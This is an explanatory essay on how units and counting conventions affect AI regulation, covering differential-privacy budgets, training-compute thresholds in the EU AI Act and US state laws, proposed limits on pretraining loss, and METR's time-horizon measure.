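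A per-user privacy guarantee would avoid the problem by treating all of a person's data as one unit. To provide it, developers need to know who contributed what, which is feasible for messages typed on a phone but difficult for text from the web. Even then, if ten friends each post about Ann's illness, the guarantee protects each friend's data separately and doesn't keep her illness secret.

Researchers disagree on what it means for two datasets to differ by one piece. The definition above counts adding or removing a piece as one difference, but some papers count replacing one piece with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a program with an ε of 2 under the first definition may have an ε as high as 4 under the second.

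The denominator can also be a period of time. In 2016 Apple began to collect statistics from its customers' devices, such as which emoji they used. Each device added random noise to the data before sending it. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software in 2017. They found that the privacy loss ε was 1 or 2 for each item sent, but a device could use up to 16 per day across four kinds of data, and this allowance reset every day.

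In the worst case, privacy losses add up, so a device that used its full daily allowance of ε = 16 for 30 days would have a total ε of 480. The largest ratio of probabilities is 7.4 for a single item with an ε of 2, about 9 million for a day, and a number with more than 200 digits for a month. The monthly total assumes that all of a device's reports could be linked, so it overstates the risk if Apple kept them apart. But a customer who read only that ε was 1 or 2 could not have known that the figure applied to one item rather than a day or a month.

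## Training-compute thresholds

The time period a number covers also matters in laws on advanced AI. The thresholds in these laws usually apply to the developer's estimate of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarizes the EU's AI Act as requiring the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

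### Totals and rates

People often write these thresholds in "FLOPs", which can mean floating-point operations (a total) or floating-point operations per second (the speed of a chip or computer). leo1oel's *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* follows a common convention in which a lowercase s marks the plural and a capital S means "per second", but the two sound the same in speech. *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, a forum post, recommends FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the rate, as with metres and metres per second.

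Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs. An Nvidia A100 performs up to 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that it performs up to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both kinds of number. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The second number is a million times smaller, but a cluster of that size reaches the first one quickly:

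$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}}=10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

This assumes that the cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed, which is what the order's limit referred to. At 40% of the maximum, training would take 29 days. A cluster at the limit needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single A100 would exceed the cluster limit in under four days if someone mistook it for a total number of operations. If someone mistook the model limit for a number of operations per second, no existing computer would come close to reaching it.

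Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, written by lawyers, confuses a total with a rate when it describes training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second (FLOPs)". If the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ were a rate, reaching it would take about ten billion H100s, so it would cover no providers. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by the law firm Cravath, correctly uses the same abbreviation for a total.

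The comments on *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* contain a less obvious case. Somebody had compared GPT-3 with the human brain, apparently using "flops" both for the brain's speed and for the total computation used to train GPT-3. Taking the numbers at face value, a commenter calculated that the training used as much computation as a brain performs in 10 million seconds, or more than 100 days, a period the original comparison left out.

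### Counting one training run

For many language models, the standard estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens it processes in training. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

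Suppose a developer trains a model with 140 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Other ways of counting give different totals for the same run.

| How the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| A multiplication and its addition count as one operation | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
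| Repeated text counts once (two passes over 7.5 trillion tokens) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Recomputed operations count too | Up to 1.68 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Chip time times peak speed, with the chips running at 40% of peak | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Above |

Counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation is legitimate, since chips perform the two in a single step, but leo1oel calls this convention the most common source of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers. Article 51 of the AI Act doesn't specify which count to use. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the Act, indirectly settles on two operations by adopting the factor of 6. Chip makers also count two, so this choice matches their published speeds.

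The annex counts tokens again each time the model trains on them. In one of its worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all, so its training compute is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader who took $D$ to be the size of the dataset would get 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Recomputation is a way of saving memory. The program discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them, which can raise the cost per parameter and token from 6 operations to 8. The Commission excludes these extra operations, but its other method of estimation can let them back in. That method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed and the chips' average utilization:

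$$C=N\cdot L\cdot H\cdot U$$

Engineers measure utilization in two ways. leo1oel explains that model FLOPs utilization counts only the operations the model requires, while hardware FLOPs utilization counts everything the chip executes, including recomputation. The annex specifies only "GPU utilisation", which could mean either. If a run has a model utilization of 30% and recomputes all activations, its hardware utilization is 40%, and using that figure instead raises the compute estimate by a third.

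Some versions of the hardware method leave utilization out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes one in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It multiplies chip-days by peak speed, which assumes that the chips never wait for data. The Forum prefers the formula when precision matters and suggests the hardware method for a first check, which it suits well because it overestimates compute.

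The Forum and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Training programs increasingly store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which lets the same chip do about twice as many operations per second. A developer who multiplies chip time by the 16-bit speed will therefore undercount an 8-bit run by half, if utilization is the same. Integer arithmetic is a harder case for the EU because the Act refers only to floating-point operations. Under a literal reading, a model trained entirely with integer arithmetic would have a total of zero. The Forum counts integer operations too, and Heim and Koessler use the term "operations" in case training moves away from floating point.

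The definition of $P$ can change the result much more. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The annex defines $P$ as the total number of parameters, which is right only because it restricts the formula to dense models, where every token uses every parameter.

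A footnote in the annex seems to name the wrong quantity. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which is small for short texts but grows with the square of their length. According to the footnote, providers can ignore this work if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. For a million tokens, a twelfth is about 83,000, and any modern language model has far more parameters than that. leo1oel instead applies the condition to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. A model with a width of 16,384 fails this condition once texts exceed about 197,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the omitted work makes up most of the computation even for a model with a trillion parameters.

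### Which work counts

Developers train a modern model in many runs and have to decide which ones to count. The Commission's annex defines "training compute" in two ways. To determine whether a model is general-purpose, which the guidelines tie to a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, providers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, they count all computation used to train the model, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (text written by other models).

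The second definition can include computation whose output isn't used to train the model. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. The definition excludes computation used for publicly available data, safety tests, auxiliary networks such as reward models, and research that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something. A failed run whose results the developer discards would therefore usually be exempt.

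Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024 to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage. They gave three reasons: research on how performance grows with compute is about pre-training, later stages usually add around 1% more compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, and developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep measuring the compute. But they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

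Their argument about size is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A model that uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning is above the EU's threshold if both stages count, but below it if only pre-training does. Much of the reinforcement learning compute is used to generate practice answers. The annex's rule on discarded samples suggests that this compute counts even when the model learns nothing from the answers, as can happen with GRPO.

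Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, produces the widest gap. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens at two operations per parameter per token, which takes another 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A student with 20 billion parameters trains on that text, which takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The student's total is 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the teacher's own training doesn't count and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it does, a 53-fold difference.

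Experts have disagreed about whether the EU counts the original model's training compute toward a distilled model's total. The Commission's annex states that providers need not include the training of the "parent" model. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the total does include the original model's compute. The confusion may come from an earlier draft, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) praised for counting the compute used to train teacher models.

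Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the resources they use on a project, including recomputation and discarded branches, because developers could hide work in any category left out. They note that the often-quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned. They would exempt existing open resources, since anyone can use those for free, but perhaps not ones that the same developer released in the previous six months. Without that exception, a company could publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero.

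| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed operations | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Discarded branches | Excluded | Excluded if only people learned from them | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | No specific rule | Counted, with rejected samples | Counted |
| Training a private teacher model | No specific rule | Excluded | Counted |
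| Work done only for safety | No specific rule | Tests excluded | Excluded, with a written justification |
| Accuracy | Approximations may change the total by under 5% | Within 30% of the estimate | Reasonable, documented estimates |

Under the Commission's 30% margin, a provider can properly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose true total is as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. This uncertainty is small compared with the effect of choosing between two conventions for counting multiply-adds, and tiny compared with the effect of how a teacher model is treated.

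The three sets of rules also differ in the unit for which they count compute. The Forum treats separately trained networks as separate models, even if they work together in one product, and would have developers report only the best variant of each base model in a period such as six months. Casper and colleagues count per project. Their rules would expose more, but they concede that a project's boundaries are partly arbitrary, because a company's research helps many models at once. They ask for itemized reports so that regulators can see how a developer set those boundaries. This seems the most useful of their proposals, since regulators could then recalculate the total under any convention.

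### The wording of the laws

None of the main laws contains a full set of rules for counting training compute. The table compares their wording, using the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025.

| Law | Threshold | Kind of operation | What the text includes | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Floating-point | The "cumulative" amount; a recital adds pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning | None |
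| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Any, with integer and floating-point as examples | Models distilled from a covered model fall under a separate clause | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models |

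Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53. Both state laws set their training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

The difference between the EU threshold and the two states' thresholds is therefore not exactly tenfold. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. The EU's recital names synthetic data, and its general formula (activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model") also covers reinforcement learning without naming it. A model that relied heavily on private synthetic data could have a noticeably larger compute total under the EU rules than under SB 53. The distillation clause in New York's 2025 text closed this gap differently, by covering the student model directly without adding the teacher model's operations to its total.

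Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the approach in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with a full licensing scheme only for companies above very high thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Dollar thresholds avoid the problem of how to count multiply-adds but have other ambiguities, such as which spending counts as AI spending. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules, because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by using compute to generate training data instead of paying people to write it.

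The EU also uses other measures. When the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, Annex XIII of the Act lets it gauge training compute from the estimated cost or duration of training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Unlike a fixed total, this ratio is the same whether a multiply-add is counted as one operation or two.

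Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, expressed the difference between the thresholds in dollars. Probably few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies, some of them European, had spent over $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. A quotation of the Act below the post gives the threshold as "greater than 1025" because the superscript was lost, though the error is too large to mislead anyone. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. The Commission can change the threshold under Article 51 (AI Act Service Desk) but had not committed to doing so.

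### Compute as a proxy for capability

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested. The estimate is cheap to produce, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Training compute also rises with the cost of training, so thresholds spare small developers. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer study.

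They don't think the details of counting matter much. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a factor of two amounts to six months' growth. The largest total in the table for the 140-billion-parameter model is five times the smallest, which amounts to about 14 months' growth. If each new generation of models is certain to cross the threshold soon, a disagreement over counting conventions only changes when that happens.

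That assumption now looks doubtful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, mostly discusses whether AI companies should measure capability by pre-training loss instead of training compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have made compute an inadequate indicator of capability. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the stronger claim that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run passing 10²⁶ FLOP.

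Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave more detail the same day, which the Chinese news site IT之家 covered in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that some of the models were trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOPs and that outsiders had generally overestimated their compute. He argued that a 10²⁶-FLOP threshold alone misses capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

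Anthropic had already proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June. The framework would cover developers whose models require more than 10²⁵ "training FLOP" and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the disclosure more credible than a plea for lighter rules would be, but outsiders can't check the efficiency comparison because Anthropic's rivals keep their own figures secret.

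Part of this dispute is about units. Anthropic's statement refers to the compute of a training run, but neither the reports of that statement nor the definition of a covered developer in the company's framework gives rules for counting it. A model that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in reinforcement learning would be below 10²⁶ FLOP on Heim and Koessler's count but above it under SB 53. Agreed counting rules would settle such questions for models near the threshold, but no choice about multiply-adds or recomputation would bring a model at a fifth of the threshold up to it.

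When a better algorithm lets a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations, a compute threshold is as clear as before but corresponds to a greater risk. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations compensates for past improvements, but it would need to be lowered again after future ones. Heim and Koessler foresaw this, although they expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities.

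Both disputes partly concern which quantity to measure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total for any one run excludes much of that work. Casper and colleagues' per-project count would include more of it, so it might track capability better than the Forum's per-model count. But it would also give higher totals for the same model, so a regulator who adopted it and kept the number 10²⁶ would in effect lower the threshold.

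## The proposed limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on pretraining loss, a score for how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The score falls as models improve. It is closer to a measure of the result of training than training compute, which measures the resources used. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on this score and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they have reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" when the score reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

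Pachocki bases his case on OpenAI's history. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. When OpenAI began giving open mathematical problems to a model at about 0.76, a series of groundbreaking results followed. Nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss, but the loss kept falling as new abilities appeared, while GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also thinks that AI systems could discover a rush of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that methods of monitoring these systems would not keep up. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, supports publishing the figures but notes that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the jump in mathematical ability.

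All the scores OpenAI has published lie between 0.7 and 1. This range is so narrow that a difference of a few hundredths, caused only by how two developers calculate the score, could decide which of them has crossed a limit.

### From probabilities to perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A program shows the model the start of the sentence and looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The program does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

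$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and their average, $L$, is 0.77. This average is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and its unit is the nat per token. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, here 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

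The table converts three values from OpenAI's essay and chart. The last row shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Unit | GPT-3.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Top of Pachocki's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per token (log-perplexity) | 0.99 | 0.761 | 0.70 |
| Bits per token | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Base-10 logarithm per token | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
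| Perplexity | 2.69 | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 37% | 47% | 50% |

A probability can't be more than 1, so its negative logarithm can't be less than 0, and perplexity can't be less than $e^0=1$. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* nevertheless reports a perplexity of around 0.76 for one model and an expected perplexity between 0.68 and 0.7 for the next step, both of which are impossible. If a rule set a limit of 0.70 and called it "perplexity", no developer could ever cross it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* correctly calls the same figures log-perplexity.

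The mistake is easy to make because Pachocki uses "perplexity" as a general name for the measure but gives its values as log-perplexities. He calls perplexity and cross-entropy loss equivalent, which is true for ranking models, since one rises whenever the other does. But a threshold must specify which of the two it uses, because a perplexity of 2.01 corresponds to a loss of 0.70 nats.

Confusing nats with bits is harder to spot, because both readings are possible. Pachocki's window lies on either side of one bit per token, or a perplexity of 2. A limit of 0.70 bits would be only 0.485 nats. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 nats in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling by about 0.156 nats a year since February. At that pace,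 the company would reach 0.70 nats in two and a half months and 0.70 bits in 19 months.

The direction of the scale is also easy to misread. Lower loss is better, so the proposed limit is a floor on loss, although news reports call it a "cap" and a "speed limit", which suggest a number that developers must stay under. Read literally, a rule that a model's log-perplexity "must not exceed 0.70" would ban every model OpenAI has released and permit only stronger ones.

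### Two series on different scales

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The table shows some of its values, as listed by 机器之心, beside OpenAI's. The rows pair models by their order in each series, so their dates do not always match.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
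| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two columns must be on different scales. If they were on the same scale, Claude 1, a chatbot from March 2023, would already have been far below a limit of 0.70. It would have given the correct token a typical probability of 73%, compared with 47% for a model that OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026. A difference in scale could also produce a gap of 0.05 between two companies, and a gap that small would look plausible.

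Kaplan warns readers against comparing the heights of the curves. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable. The press accounts give Anthropic's values without a unit, and readers can't infer the unit from the values alone. Several conversions would bring OpenAI's figures into roughly the same range as Anthropic's. For example, GPT-6.2's loss is 0.33 in base-10 logarithms, and about 0.27 in bits per byte if its tokens average four bytes. Measuring loss on easier texts could also bring the figures into that range without a change of unit.

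From the first model to the latest released one, the loss fell by similar proportions, 23% at OpenAI and 24% at Anthropic. A change of unit would not affect these percentages, because it multiplies every value in a series by the same constant. A change of dataset would affect them, so the close match may be a coincidence.

The bends in the two curves look less alike. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and about seven times as fast afterwards. According to the values in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at almost the same pace, 0.017 a year, from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Ending with Anthropic's unreleased September model instead gives 0.046 a year, or 2.6 times the early pace, but Cotra and Denain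 left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit. The Anthropic figures are differences between end points, not fitted lines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that "the shapes are comparable" needs a rule about which models to include.

### How the tokenizer changes the score

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and each developer can design its own. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 4,000-byte file of computer code into 1,000 tokens, and a model's losses on them add up to 761 nats, or 0.761 per token. A second tokenizer cuts the same file into 1,100 tokens. A model that uses this tokenizer and predicts the file equally well also has a total loss of 761 nats, but its loss per token is 0.692. Only the second model would be inside Pachocki's window.

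A tokenizer with longer tokens has the opposite effect. If it splits the file into 900 tokens, the same total loss is 0.846 per token, so the model looks weaker although it predicts the file just as well.

OpenAI's own series may contain a break of this kind. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens. If it split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a figure invented for illustration, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be 0.859 on the old scale. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which looks almost flat, would then be larger than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The early decline would also be steeper than it appears, and by a rough calculation the acceleration in 2026 would be about fourfold instead of sevenfold. If OpenAI did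 correct for the change, the chart needs no such adjustment.

### Bits per byte

The remedy for differences between tokenizers is to divide by something that doesn't depend on them. A file has the same number of bytes however a program cuts it up. If it has $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes, and the loss is $L$ nats per token, the total loss is $NL$ nats. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits, and dividing by $B$ gives the loss in bits per byte:

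$$\text{BPB}=\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

For the first tokenizer in the example this is (1,000/4,000) × 0.761/0.693 = 0.274. For the second it is (1,100/4,000) × 0.692/0.693, which is also 0.274. The unit fixes the base of the logarithm as well, since a bit always means base 2. (A small discrepancy remains, because a model can usually produce the same text through several sequences of tokens, and evaluators normally count only the standard one.)

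Bits per byte also measure how well a model can compress text. A model that predicts text can be used to compress it, and the total loss is very nearly the size of the compressed file. Here the total is 1,098 bits, or 137 bytes, so the model could shrink the file to about a twenty-ninth of its original size, not counting the size of the model. Pachocki likewise describes pretraining as training a compressor.

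Converting a published loss per token to bits per byte also requires the average token length in bytes on that dataset. GPT-6.2 would score 0.37 bits per byte at three bytes per token and 0.22 at five. If Anthropic's figures were in bits per byte, the first score would put GPT-6.2 behind Claude 1 and the second ahead of Anthropic's best unreleased model. A company that publishes a loss per token should therefore publish the token and byte counts too.

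### Datasets and formats

Loss depends on the text used to measure it, and no conversion factor corrects for this. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. Code is more repetitive than most prose, so a model can usually predict it better. Suppose one model scores 0.30 bits per byte on code and 0.80 on novels, and another scores 0.33 and 0.75. The first is better on code and the second on novels. A limit of 0.31 would stop the first model if the evaluators measured loss on code, but would stop neither if they used novels.

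Pachocki acknowledges the problem in a footnote. GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they trained on, and he suggests that general text would be more informative for comparing them with modern models. He chose the codebase because OpenAI relies on those numbers most.

Formatting can change the score even when the content is the same. If someone replaces the tabs in the 4,000-byte file with spaces, it may grow to 4,600 bytes. The extra spaces are easy to predict, so the total loss might stay near 1,098 bits, but the score would drop from 0.274 to 0.239 bits per byte. That drop is numerically most of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's scale, whatever its unit. The writing system also affects the score, because an English letter takes one byte in the usual encoding and a Chinese character takes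 three. The score also depends on how much earlier text the model is given, since the end of a long program is easier to predict with the beginning in context.

When a dataset is small, a difference like the 0.002 between the scores of OpenAI's o1 and o3 might disappear or reverse on other code, even though each model's score on that dataset is definite. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data.

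### Microsoft's comparison

One comparison between companies avoids most of these problems. After Pachocki's essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the base model of MAI-2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819. Microsoft measured this on OpenAI's evaluation data, with OpenAI's permission, and MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models. Suleyman therefore called the numbers directly comparable and put MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

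PYMNTS reports that Suleyman said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Both this statement and the earlier one are right, because this one is about companies in general. Suleyman said that future comparisons might need bits per byte, because companies use different tokenizers. He said they might also need different evaluation datasets, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data was a special case.

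Even here, equal scores may not reflect exactly equal ability. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, they will have learned naming habits and a house style that MAI-2 has not. Equal scores would then understate how well MAI-2 predicts code in general.

A shared dataset would need to be private, or it would soon end up in somebody's training data, and it would have to be held by someone all the companies trust. Without a shared dataset, each company could measure the same two public models on its own data and give its scores relative to theirs, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. That would fix a zero and a unit for each company, but a model halfway between the two on OpenAI's code might not be halfway between them on Anthropic's data.

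### The unknown floor

Pachocki lists comparability between companies as one of four difficulties. He also accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses advances made outside pretraining, such as written reasoning. His fourth difficulty is that a loss of 0 is impossible for real text, because it would mean predicting every token with certainty, and some of what programmers write is arbitrary. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, which nobody knows.

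The floor affects how large a step looks. Going from 0.761 to 0.70 lowers the loss by 8%, but it removes 23% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.50 and 38% if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in ability. A series of limits spaced 0.05 apart would therefore become more permissive as it went down, because each step would allow a larger increase in ability.

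### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mostly because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's chart, o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5, but it scores well above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. A limit set between their two losses would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. He also argues that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. These objections would stand even if every company used the same unit, because they are about whether loss is the right thing to limit.

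Some ways to game the measure depend on how a rule defines it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, and tolerating a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. A developer could also raise the measured loss by changing the tokenizer. A model at 0.69 nats per token would score 0.767 with a tokenizer that produced 10% fewer tokens, if it predicted the text equally well. A limit in bits per byte would remove that option, but a developer could still choose when to take the measurement. Kaplan expects that under a limit some companies would move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, and Pachocki agrees that the boundary between stages can blur. A limit on "pretraining loss" would therefore also have to define when pretraining ends.

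## Capability thresholds given in hours, multiples and index points

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later stages of training. In their safety frameworks, AI companies instead tie most promises of stronger safeguards to what a finished model can do. Evaluators measure this in hours of human work, multiples of an earlier pace, and points on an index that combines many tests.

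### Hours of human work

The best-known measure in hours is METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length:

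$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached a 50% time horizon of about 27 hours by November, up from about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

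According to METR, a 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Aigazine treated the horizon as working time when it described METR's chart as tracking how long different models can work on complex problems. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

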